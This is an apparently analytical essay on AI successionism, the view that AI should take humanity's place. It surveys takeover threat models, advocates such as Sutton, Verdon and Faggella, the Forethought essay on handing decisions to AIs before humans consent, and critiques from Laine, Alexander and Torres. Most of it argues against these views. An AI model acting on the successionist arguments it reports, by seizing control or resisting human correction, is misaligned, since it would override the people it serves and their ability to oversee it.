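Or one can hold, as Finneron-Burns does, that people who never exist have no complaint. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper acknowledges that extinction would not be so bad on a person-affecting view of this kind. Machines that nobody builds then lose nothing, so the 10⁵⁸ drops out of the calculation, as do the future human lives. Only *V* remains, and replacement is a loss if *V* is above zero. But this works only before anyone builds the machines. Once they exist, their interests count too, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that minds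 that experience thousands of subjective years in a calendar year could have very strong claims.

A different reply is that even if the machine future would be better, no one has to bring it about. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that when enough is at stake, people ought to do whatever has the best results, regardless of other moral constraints and of their freedom to give weight to their own concerns. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have weaker rights than people alive today, and that this is incompatible with strong longtermism. These arguments don't make *V* any larger, but they would allow humans to refuse to be replaced even if *V* were zero.

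### Allowing successors and wanting to be replaced

Someone can count machine descendants as part of humanity and still want *Homo sapiens* to survive, just as a couple can treat an adopted child as a full member of the family without wanting the child to replace anyone. The definitions cover who would belong to humanity if they existed, not whether machines should replace humans.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and digital minds share resources. If digital minds had 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans had 0.01 per cent, the digital minds would have nearly everything they could want, and humans might still be far richer than they are now. However, 0.01 per cent of 10⁵⁸ lives is 10⁵⁴ lives, so someone who only adds up welfare would object to giving humans even that share. The compromise appeals to people who think morality might involve more than adding up welfare.

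Greaves and MacAskill clearly oppose a takeover by machines, and their argument for preventing one doesn't depend on machine descendants. They describe the fear that an AI system might improve itself until it was far more capable than people, then seize resources and eliminate or permanently suppress humanity. They judge such a disaster "as bad as or worse than human extinction" and put its probability over the coming century at 0.1 per cent or more, which they consider highly conservative. They also estimate that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such disasters, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Even with only 10¹⁴ lives at stake, and no digital minds among them, every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on mosquito nets.

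But the loss of the human species is not their main objection. They note that an AI in control might settle the stars and create a huge workforce of other AIs, whose lives could matter morally. How good that world would be depends largely on what the AI in charge wants, which might be something as pointless as making as many paperclips as possible. If it wanted its subjects to flourish, and they did, a calculation that counted only welfare could favour the takeover.

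Bostrom's 2002 list of disasters includes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One could argue that "Earth-originating intelligent life" has survived, since the machine comes from Earth and is extremely intelligent. Bostrom can still call this an existential disaster because his definition also covers the loss of potential.

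In the Truthdig article, Torres calls it a "sneaky move" to define humanity so that it includes posthumans, and accuses transhumanists and longtermists of being mostly indifferent to the end of our species. It is hard to call Greaves and MacAskill sneaky, because they state their definition plainly in a footnote, although few people who hear a longtermist warn of "human extinction" will have read it. The charge of indifference is stronger. Torres says Elon Musk isn't worried that we will be replaced, only about *what* might replace us, and the same is true of anyone who thinks only welfare counts. But Greaves and MacAskill assume this only for the sake of the calculation, and argue that their conclusion holds under several other assumptions. Ord writes of "us being transformed", which is a hope for what people might become and need not involve replacing anyone.

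Moravec is the exception, since he did tell humans to bow out. He thought intelligent machines were inevitable unless some cataclysm intervened, so he was partly advising people on how to respond to their arrival. In 1995, according to Elon University, he said that most of us would starve if technological progress were reversed, and proposed that people change themselves and build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. But he also welcomed the prospect of humanity's end. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, he called himself a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a century left, and he offered ideas for speeding up its end.

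## What do AI successionists argue, and does the argument hold?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Few people went as far as Moravec in 1989, but by 2025 enough agreed with him to fill a room at the New York Academy of Sciences. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Successionists want to avoid only final extinction.

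In 2026, the writer Rudolf Laine distinguished two ways AI could take humanity's place. AI might steer the future while humans live on, whether it treats them well or badly. Or humans and animals might be gone, leaving AI as the only thing that has experiences. Someone who accepts the second more or less has to accept the first, since people who no longer exist can't steer anything. But plenty of people can imagine letting machines run the world without wanting the human race to end.

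Laine finds the mildest version of AI steering reasonable. For instance, AI officials who couldn't be bribed might make better kinds of government possible. He objects to the idea that humans should stop judging what is good, for the world or even for themselves.

### Who holds the view

The best-known successionist remark comes second-hand. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015, meaning someone who prefers humans to the digital life of the future. Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI, which he helped found. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff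 to his connections* gives more of his testimony, in which he said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

Musk had an interest in appearing as humanity's defender at that trial. But the physicist Max Tegmark also heard Page argue for digital life, and in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) he wrote that Page argued passionately that such life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Torres quotes these words as Page's, but they are Tegmark's summary. In Tegmark's account, Page expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free, which is a much milder claim than saying that everyone's death would be fine.

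Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

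Sutton also encourages people to feel good about it. He asked Patel's listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick had used that phrase for impartial concern with everyone's good, but Sutton meant something closer to a history of the cosmos in four stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things it has designed. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back.

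The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he calls it a "meta-religion" and asks people to have faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, which they can help along by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and an e/acc website quoted by Astral Codex Ten expresses "no affinity for biological humans". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. These endorsements are weak evidence of what either man thinks about extinction, since many people use the label to mean little more than a liking for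 technology and a dislike of regulation.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more particular about what should come next. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it rule the world instead of humanity. He thinks it should have more "potentia", his term, taken from Spinoza, for all the powers that living things use to keep themselves going. He dismisses the hope of keeping humans in charge forever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

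Faggella held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025 and another in New York that September. A Vox reporter attended the New York event after agreeing to name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could carry it further. Afterwards, a biologist said he hoped that humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to succeed. A researcher from a large AI company said that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

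Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Torres places it close to the mainstream of Silicon Valley. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he hears it constantly at dinners and parties, thinks its believers are few but hold very influential positions. These are impressions, formed mostly at gatherings that would attract believers, and attending a symposium doesn't mean agreeing with its theme. The former congressman Brad Carson, for example, spoke in New York and said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

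### The quarrel over who should steer

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about AI steering the future. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to driverless cars. They say that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

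Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

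Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

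Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make it more exact. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that someone can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A passenger in a driverless car, for example, has given up steering but still chooses the destination. By this definition, a cancer drug designed by AI takes little control away from anyone. An economy in which AI decides what to reward is harder to classify, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei offered such an economy only as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's decisions could derive from human values.

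Nobody in this dispute proposed that humans should die out. Amodei argued for keeping people in charge because self-determination is worth keeping even where giving it up would make things more efficient or secure, which differs from anything successionists care about. Someone who accepts his argument can agree that machines would govern better and still oppose letting them govern.

### The argument in four steps

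The people in the New York audience had different reasons for their views, but most of what they said fits a short argument:

1. What makes a being valuable is some property it has, such as intelligence, consciousness or welfare, and it doesn't matter what kind of being has it.
2. AI could have more of this property than humans do.
3. A future in which AI replaced humanity would therefore be better than one in which humans carried on.
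4. So people may bring that future about, or even ought to.

The philosopher Derek Shiller comes closest to setting out this argument in full, in a 2017 paper in defence of artificial replacement. He starts from the principle that if people can make the world much better for future generations through a comparatively small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so. Artificial creatures might get more out of the planet's limited resources than we do. Shiller concludes, in a passage Torres quotes, that we should "engineer our extinction" and leave those resources to creatures with better lives.

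The successionist argument starts with the carrier-neutral view, which people who value humanity for its own sake reject. We can assume for now that the view is true.

Sutton often combines this argument with a separate claim that succession is inevitable. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The death of the Sun is also inevitable, but nobody thinks we should hasten it. Verdon's appeal to the direction of the universe has the same gap. Knowing where things are heading can help people prepare, but they still have to decide whether to welcome the outcome.

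Sutton's four reasons are also less certain than he thinks. Even without a world government, many countries have banned human cloning and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. His last reason may be the strongest, since humans did take over the planet from stronger animals by being cleverer. But it is also a reason to worry about building superintelligence, as Sutton's opponents argue.

### Could machines have more of what matters?

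The second step is easy to believe if intelligence is what matters. Wang wrote his warning about a handover after an Anthropic model made a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem. But very few successionists say that intelligence alone is enough. Faggella's "flame" is consciousness, so a galaxy of brilliant machines that felt nothing would fail by his own standard. It would be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children".

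Scientists disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and Seth, Block and Tononi are among the doubters. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with what the main scientific theories say consciousness requires. They concluded that none of the systems was a strong candidate, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system that met the requirements. Their method assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever performs them, which Seth and others deny.

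Asking machines whether they have feelings won't settle the question. They learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe joy, pain and boredom, so they could talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. This also weakens the consolation offered by the AI researcher in New York, because a machine could reproduce everything humans ever wrote about love even if no one were left who loved.

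Tegmark raised a similar worry about uploading a mind to a computer, quoted in Axios' *Life's third act* (2017). If the upload is an "unconscious zombie", he asked, isn't uploading yourself equivalent to suicide, even though your friends may not notice? If unconscious AIs replaced humanity, no humans would be left to notice, and the AIs might continue for billions of years.

How sure would someone need to be? Take the figures from the earlier example, in which the human future contains 100 units of welfare and the machine future contains 120 if the machines are conscious and none if they aren't. With a probability *p* that they are conscious, the machine future has an expected value of 120 × *p*. It beats the human future only if

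*p* > 100 ÷ 120, or about 83 per cent.

Nobody has good grounds for being that confident today. If the machine future would contain ten times as much welfare as the human one, a probability above 10 per cent would be enough. So the second step can hold despite a lot of doubt, but only if the machine future would contain far more welfare, and only for someone willing to gamble everything of value on that estimate.

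Consciousness may not be enough to make AI a worthy successor either. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an optimistic future in which robots argue about politics, make art that we couldn't understand and remember their human forebears fondly. He would be fairly content with that. At the other extreme, a machine turns the galaxy into paperclips. Between the two, he sees many ways to lose things he cares about. A million copies of one AI might work together more like a single mind than like a nation. If humans make art partly to impress one another, machines with nobody to impress might not make any. Music may be an accident of how the human brain works, so machines might not care for it.

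Alexander thinks people who hope to avoid all this by merging with the machines may be disappointed. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the computers improved until the human had nothing to add. A merged mind might be useful for a similarly short time.

Most successionists would accept much of this, since they want a worthy successor, not just any successor. But then their argument doesn't support building AI as fast as possible. Alexander thinks that the kind of AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". If he is right, successionists should be among the first to ask for more time.

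### Would a world of machines be better?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the third step in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of humans. Christiano noted that a universe full of machines achieving their goals could be good in two ways. The machines might share our values, or they might have different values and flourish by their own standards, so that we could be happy for them as we might be for a thriving alien civilisation. He called an AI a good successor if handing the universe to it would be reasonable.

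Christiano didn't think that every capable AI would be a good successor. One sign he considered was whether the AI would have treated humans well if their positions had been reversed. He also warned against trusting sympathy, because people can feel sorry for a machine just because of how it looks or talks. He still wanted more people to study the question, since a good successor might be an alternative if nobody could work out how to make AI share human values. He was much more cautious than Sutton, because he thought that step three could be true of some machines but that nobody yet knew which.

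Laine doubts that anyone could know it in the way the argument needs. He imagines a walker in a forest meeting a Forest Successionist, who offers to replace the forest with one that is even more of a forest, made of plastic plants and drones. The walker says he prefers real plants and, when asked what he likes about them, mentions how they grow and smell, the insects, and the rustling in the wind. The successionist promises artificial versions with more of each, and accuses him of robbing future generations. Laine argues that nobody can list what is good about a forest completely enough to be sure that a machine built to maximise the list would leave nothing out, and he thinks it would be even harder to make such a list for love or happiness.

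Several of Laine's readers thought he had chosen an easy target. One replied that plastic plants would obviously be worse, but described a forest that would be better, with trees as tall as redwoods that bear peaches and walnuts, mushrooms that light the paths at night, and bears that never attack anyone. This reader pointed out that many American forests are what loggers left behind, and that a blight has all but wiped out the chestnuts that once grew in them, and asked why anyone should defend those forests just as they are. Another reader said the Forest Successionist was right.

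The first reader's forest shows that some replacements would be improvements. But the same reader would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. That is a large concession, since successionists who accept extinction accept the loss of the only humanity there is. The reader's view would be consistent with machines filling the galaxy but leaving the Earth to humans.

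The parable is also an odd fit, because its visitors can walk through the old forest and the new one and say which they prefer. If AI replaced humans, humans would be in the position of the trees, and the only ones left to make the comparison would be the successors, who could hardly be neutral.

Laine's second objection is to people who name a single quantity as the source of all value. He often hears that it is complexity, because brains and societies are complex. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The text of *Hamlet* has patterns, such as common words, so a program can compress it. A string of random letters of the same length has no patterns, so the program has to list every letter. By this measure the random letters are more complex than *Hamlet*, and if complexity were the source of all value, the best possible universe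 would be pure noise.

If the goal were to maximise entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder, the best outcome would be everything dispersed into a thin gas, while maximising its opposite would leave everything frozen still. Laine suspects that "intelligence" avoids such results only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to see what would maximise it.

Mathematicians have proposed better measures, such as Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is how long a computer takes to produce a thing from its shortest description. Noise and a blank page both score low. A successionist could adopt this measure, but the main reason to prefer it here is that it ranks *Hamlet* above noise, as we already did. If a future machine scored very well on logical depth and we found it worthless, we would probably reject the measure rather than change our opinion of the machine.

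One of Laine's readers defended Faggella on this point, speaking only for their own interpretation. On that reading, potentia means life growing richer in ways that respect individuals, not a quantity to increase without limit. The worthy-successor project is about what kind of process should shape the future, and it doesn't assume that AI will replace humans. If this interpretation is correct, the objection about noise doesn't apply to Faggella's view. But a process that respects individuals would have to respect the eight billion people alive now, which makes the fourth step harder to defend.

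The third step also fails to compare a world of machines alone with the right alternative, a world of machines and humans, which Shulman and Bostrom proposed. Shiller's argument excludes this alternative because it is about making the best possible use of limited resources. For anyone who isn't trying to maximise a total, having slightly more happy machines is a poor reason to have no people.

### The living have not agreed

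Alexander tests the fourth step by imagining a fleet of aliens on their way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks that if humans could stop them with a computer virus, even Page would want to use it. Alexander compares calling this speciesist to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

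His reason is that people's rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' superiority. A utilitarian might reply that humans should give way if the aliens would really be so much happier. That is hard to believe, and most successionists express a different view. Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people.

That condition is hard to reconcile with his other statements. If succession is inevitable, it will happen even to people who refuse it. And when he said it would be OK for AIs to wipe out humanity if humans were holding the universe back, he didn't say that anyone would have to agree first. Taken seriously, his condition would rule out that outcome and most of the others that worry people.

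Shiller's principle has a similar difficulty, because it applies only when the harm to living people is comparatively small. Killing them would do too much harm to qualify, and so would preventing them from having children, at least for most of those who want children. Only the replacement case clearly meets his condition, because the decline there is free and gradual, and nobody would need to engineer it.

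Humanity can't consent to its own extinction by majority vote, because a majority can't agree on someone else's behalf that he should die or have no descendants. A majority can choose a government for everybody because the minority can go on living under it and try again at the next election. Extinction would need everyone's consent, and a single couple who wanted a child could refuse.

Sutton has a better argument about control. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a Toronto conference in 2023 that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and that in some settings they might be more like citizens than tools. Sutton has also asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. If machines become conscious, people will owe them something, and one of Laine's readers worried that humans in control might cause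 AI systems an enormous amount of suffering. But by the same comparisons, AI systems would have no right to displace humans, because citizens have no right to evict each other, and parents and children have no right to switch each other off.

At the same conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tried to calm fears of violence by saying that there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the great auk are counterexamples, and humans contributed to the loss of many other species. Perhaps he meant that nobody set out to destroy these species in order to dominate, which would often be true; the sailors who helped wipe out the dodo, for example, were not hostile to it.

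The appeal to rights does not cover every case, because humans could lose their place without anybody violating their property rights, as another of Laine's readers pointed out. People might sell their land to companies run by AI, let AI make more and more of their decisions, and have fewer children because they preferred the company of machines. Each choice would be voluntary, even though nobody would have chosen the overall result. Chin and colleagues add that the disruption AI causes can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. If such a gradual loss is wrong, it must be because of what people lose or how well they understood their choices.

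Some people believe humans should hand over decisions to AI even before most people agree to it. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing off to AIs that reflect philosophically, because they are more likely to find the right answers to moral questions and less likely to make horrendous errors. The essay considers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, and replies that carrying on as we are would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. This reply is somewhat persuasive for beings who will exist whatever we decide and whose interests humans may ignore. But people who lose a say they already have are wronged in a way that merely possible beings are not.

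Laine answers the fourth step by arguing that people may protect their lives and their descendants without first proving that this would be best for the universe. A reader objected that AIs could make the same argument for themselves and take everything. If rights mean only holding on to what one has, the reader is right, and the stronger party wins. Alexander's version avoids this problem because it applies to both sides, so humans may not wipe out the aliens' home planet either.

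### A decision nobody could take back

If humans stay in charge, they can still decide to hand control to machines later, but they probably can't undo a handover that turns out to be a mistake. This is a reason to wait that doesn't depend on valuing humans more than machines.

A successionist might answer that every year of delay wastes starlight that could have supported enormous numbers of happy minds. But in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the universe's resources will last for billions of years. Handing the future to machines that turned out to feel nothing would be such a disaster. So someone who cares only about total welfare should be willing to wait a very long time to find out whether machines are conscious and what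 their lives would be like.

Waiting is also dangerous, because humans might destroy themselves first or, as the reader who worried about AI suffering suggested, end up under a permanent tyranny. Competing companies and governments may not be able to wait even if they want to. These are reasons to prefer some plans for the next few decades to others, but none of them makes a permanent handover now look safe.

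Another reader imagined people in fifty years who know a future AI model well and find it wise, kind and poetic. They prefer it to any child they might have, and let it continue as their descendant instead. The reader asked why someone who expects to hold that opinion correctly one day shouldn't adopt it today. But those people would have observed the AI's behavior for years, and they might have a tested theory of consciousness. Nobody has that evidence now, so expecting to agree with them later isn't a good enough reason to let an AI replace our descendants.

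Even machines wiser than humans might need someone to correct them. In the comments on *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, an online post, one commenter suggested that AIs could be in charge and keep some humans around to help whenever the AIs got stuck. Another replied that this depends on why the AIs are stuck. If their own values are the problem, fixing it might require something the AIs don't want, and the humans could help only if they still had the power to insist on it.

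## Does the history explain successionism, and does that count against it?

In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", by which he meant humanity. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to be welcoming the replacement of our species. The metaphor doesn't necessarily imply that, because a computer keeps its bootloader for the next time it starts, and Musk didn't say what should happen to humanity afterwards. Six months before the post, he had presented himself in court as humanity's defender against Larry Page.

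Critics of successionism think this way of talking has a long history, and that the history explains where successionism came from. If intelligence is what must survive, concern for it protects humans while they are its only carriers. Once machines can carry it better, the same concern counts against humans, because they use up resources that a better carrier could use. This can happen without anyone becoming crueller or giving up a principle. On this account, the outlook of Bernal's generation was always going to become successionism when computers got good enough, and eugenicists had already judged some people to be poor carriers and sterilised them.

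### Who makes the charge

Few critics make this whole argument. Tyler Austin Harper supplied much of the history in a 2021 review of Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, but he was criticising research on how to prevent extinction, and successionists want something quite different. He complained that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, although Moynihan admires Stapledon and recommends "bioenhancement" as the path to the future. Harper still thought the researchers' aims were laudable. Torres had written in an article that Nick Bostrom's philosophy contained all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe, and Harper called that article "rather hyperbolic".

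Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, put less weight on eugenics and more on the fears of powerful people. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that mankind had, for the first time, the tools to exterminate itself. Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* had opened in Tokyo a year earlier, and it so disturbed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, that he set out to build benevolent robots. Harper thinks such panics spread when elites fear for their privileges, and rest on a belief that humans are too vicious and selfish to save themselves. That belief could make a successor look attractive, but Harper objects to it because it discourages people from trying to prevent disasters.

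The fear of extinction is also about a century older than eugenics. *Why We Started to Fear Extinction* (2024), a blog post introducing a clip of Harper discussing a forthcoming book, traces the fear to the late 18th century. So eugenicists could have shaped the fear, but they could not have created it.

Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that this history continues into the present. After the Second World War, Julian Huxley combined eugenics with the new language of human rights in a secular religion he called evolutionary humanism. His colleague C. P. Blacker, a physician, wanted eugenics to produce more intelligent people to manage the nuclear rivalry. According to Kellis, evolutionary humanism then became transhumanism, the movement where Bostrom's definition of existential risk originated.

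Torres makes the charge most directly, calling the wish for digital successors "digital eugenics". In Torres's account, the old eugenicists wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, while transhumanists want a new species to dominate all humans. Digital eugenicists want to do without biology altogether. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also traced the race to build human-level AI back to Anglo-American eugenics, in a paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

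Torres extends the charge to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence now. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a report from their institute saying that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Yudkowsky has also said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

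R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, doubted that many people hold all these views together, and asked Torres about it in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* By October 2026 Torres was using "TESCREAL" to name the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. The label covers both the people who want to be replaced and the people trying to stop it, so it can't explain why they disagree.

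In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the poet and critic Adam Kirsch describes two groups converging on the same idea, rather than a line of descent. Both could accept the end of our species, radical environmentalists because they think it would free the rest of nature, and transhumanists because they think it would make room for something better. In his New Atlantis review, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, Charles Rubin presents Kirsch as arguing that both groups appeal to people who are committed to science but yearn for an absolute moral demand, and who find one in the sacrifice of humanity. Rubin doubts that this fits transhumanists, since Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, promises immortality and new kinds of sexual pleasure. He also thinks Kirsch surrenders by ending the book with the hope that we are not unlucky enough to belong to the last generation.

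People can evidently stop minding about human extinction without first coming to value the human mind. Kirsch's environmentalists do not prize intelligence, which makes it harder to blame successionism on a growing regard for it. The review quotes David Benatar asking what is so special about a world that contains "moral agents and rational deliberators".

### Would better carriers have to replace us?

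The critics also have to explain why humans would have to go if machines could carry what matters. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) discusses the coexistence view, that posthumans should exist and our species should survive beside them, and finds it implausible. Torres argues that in a world run by posthumans, humans would be useless and would take up resources posthumans could use for something else, so humans would soon die out. Torres therefore dislikes the word "successionism", which suggests that only people who want wholly separate AIs to displace us are a danger. On this reasoning, someone like Sam Altman, who has talked of merging with machines, would also bring about human extinction.

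The astronomer Milan Ćirković predicts the opposite in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a reply to Kirsch. He argues that new forms of life need not extinguish old ones. Microbes that use oxygen did not wipe out those that live without it. Bacteria found more places to live after complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. He thinks Kirsch has overlooked this, as have many transhumanists who call AI the next step in evolution.

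But all his examples are very large groups. Bacteria have survived as a group even though countless bacterial species have presumably died out. Humans are a single species, and the closest comparison is with the other species of the genus *Homo*, such as the Neanderthals, which are all extinct. Torres's prediction also has a weakness, because it assumes successors who care about little except efficiency, and people preserve many things that are of no use to them. Whether humans survived would depend on what the machines wanted and how much power humans had kept, and we can't infer either from the history of life on Earth.

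Ćirković's second defence is that a world where nobody had a human body need not be "the world without our values". This will not reassure Kirsch or Torres, who complain that people have started to treat humans as mere containers for values, because he is only saying that those values could survive without humans.

Ćirković is more convincing when he denies that transhumanists and antihumanist environmentalists are natural allies. Transhumanists want human knowledge and creativity to continue in some form, while the antihumanists would be content for them to stop. He compares the positions to a triangle in which transhumanism and ordinary humanism lie close together and antihumanism lies far from both. Kirsch could answer that human beings would be missing from both the transhumanist and the antihumanist future, so the two positions look closer to someone who cares about human beings. That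 reply applies only to transhumanists who accept human extinction, and Ćirković says that most don't, though he offers no survey.

### What successionists took from the past

Resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Wells, Haldane and today's successionists all learned from Darwin that species change and disappear, and people who start from the same facts can reach similar ideas independently. A citation of an earlier writer or a borrowed phrase is better evidence.

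Hans Moravec's influence is the easiest to document. The economist Robin Hanson titled his 2023 essay "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", after Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, calls today's techno-utopians the "contemporary emissaries" of Moravec and Kurzweil, which is fair for some of them.

The interwar writers have a less direct connection to successionism. Bostrom discussed Haldane, Bernal and Huxley in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), so transhumanists had claimed them as ancestors by then, but a movement that writes its own history may choose ancestors it discovered later. Stapledon's influence is easier to trace in one respect. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited *Star Maker* with the idea of surrounding a star with structures that collect its light, and "Dyson swarms" now power the computers in many visions of a digital future. However,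 one can take an engineering idea from a novel without adopting its values. *Cosmos-politanism*, an academic history of transhumanism since the First World War, opens with Stapledon imagining perfected humans who look back on us as "quaint prehistoric monkeys". The epigraph is apt, but it isn't evidence that Sutton or Faggella has read Stapledon.

People who have held successionist views tend to cite recent books. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he used to believe in successionism and credits Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* with the best statement of it. Tegmark divides life into three stages. Evolution fixes nearly everything about the simplest organisms. Humans can learn, and so redesign their own behaviour, but are largely stuck with their bodies. Machines could redesign both. Shapiro's other example is Faggella, whose favourite term comes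 from Spinoza, who wrote two centuries before eugenics.

In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) report that four technology leaders, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman, have all said they like the novels of Iain M. Banks. In Banks's Culture, a civilisation run by enormously intelligent machines, people live long, pampered lives. Readers who wanted to live there would be happy to let machines govern, but they would have no reason to want humans gone.

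A larger difficulty for the critics is that valuing intelligence or welfare in any carrier isn't enough to make someone a successionist. Greaves, MacAskill and Yudkowsky all value it this way, yet they are among those who warn most loudly against an AI takeover. The older change in outlook made successionism thinkable, but something else must explain why some people who share the outlook welcome AI successors and others dread them. Part of the explanation may be what they expect the machines to be like. Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity suggests that he would accept the trade in principle, but he doesn't expect the machines that companies are building to care about anyone or have any fun. So the critics are right that his opposition depends on a prediction about the machines, and could change if the prediction did.

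The comparison with eugenics is also partly true and partly exaggerated. Like eugenicists, successionists rank lives by their quality and expect the better ones to inherit the Earth. But eugenicists usually put people like themselves at the top, while successionists include themselves among those to be replaced. This makes successionists more consistent, but it doesn't reassure the other people who would be replaced.

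### Explanations from the present

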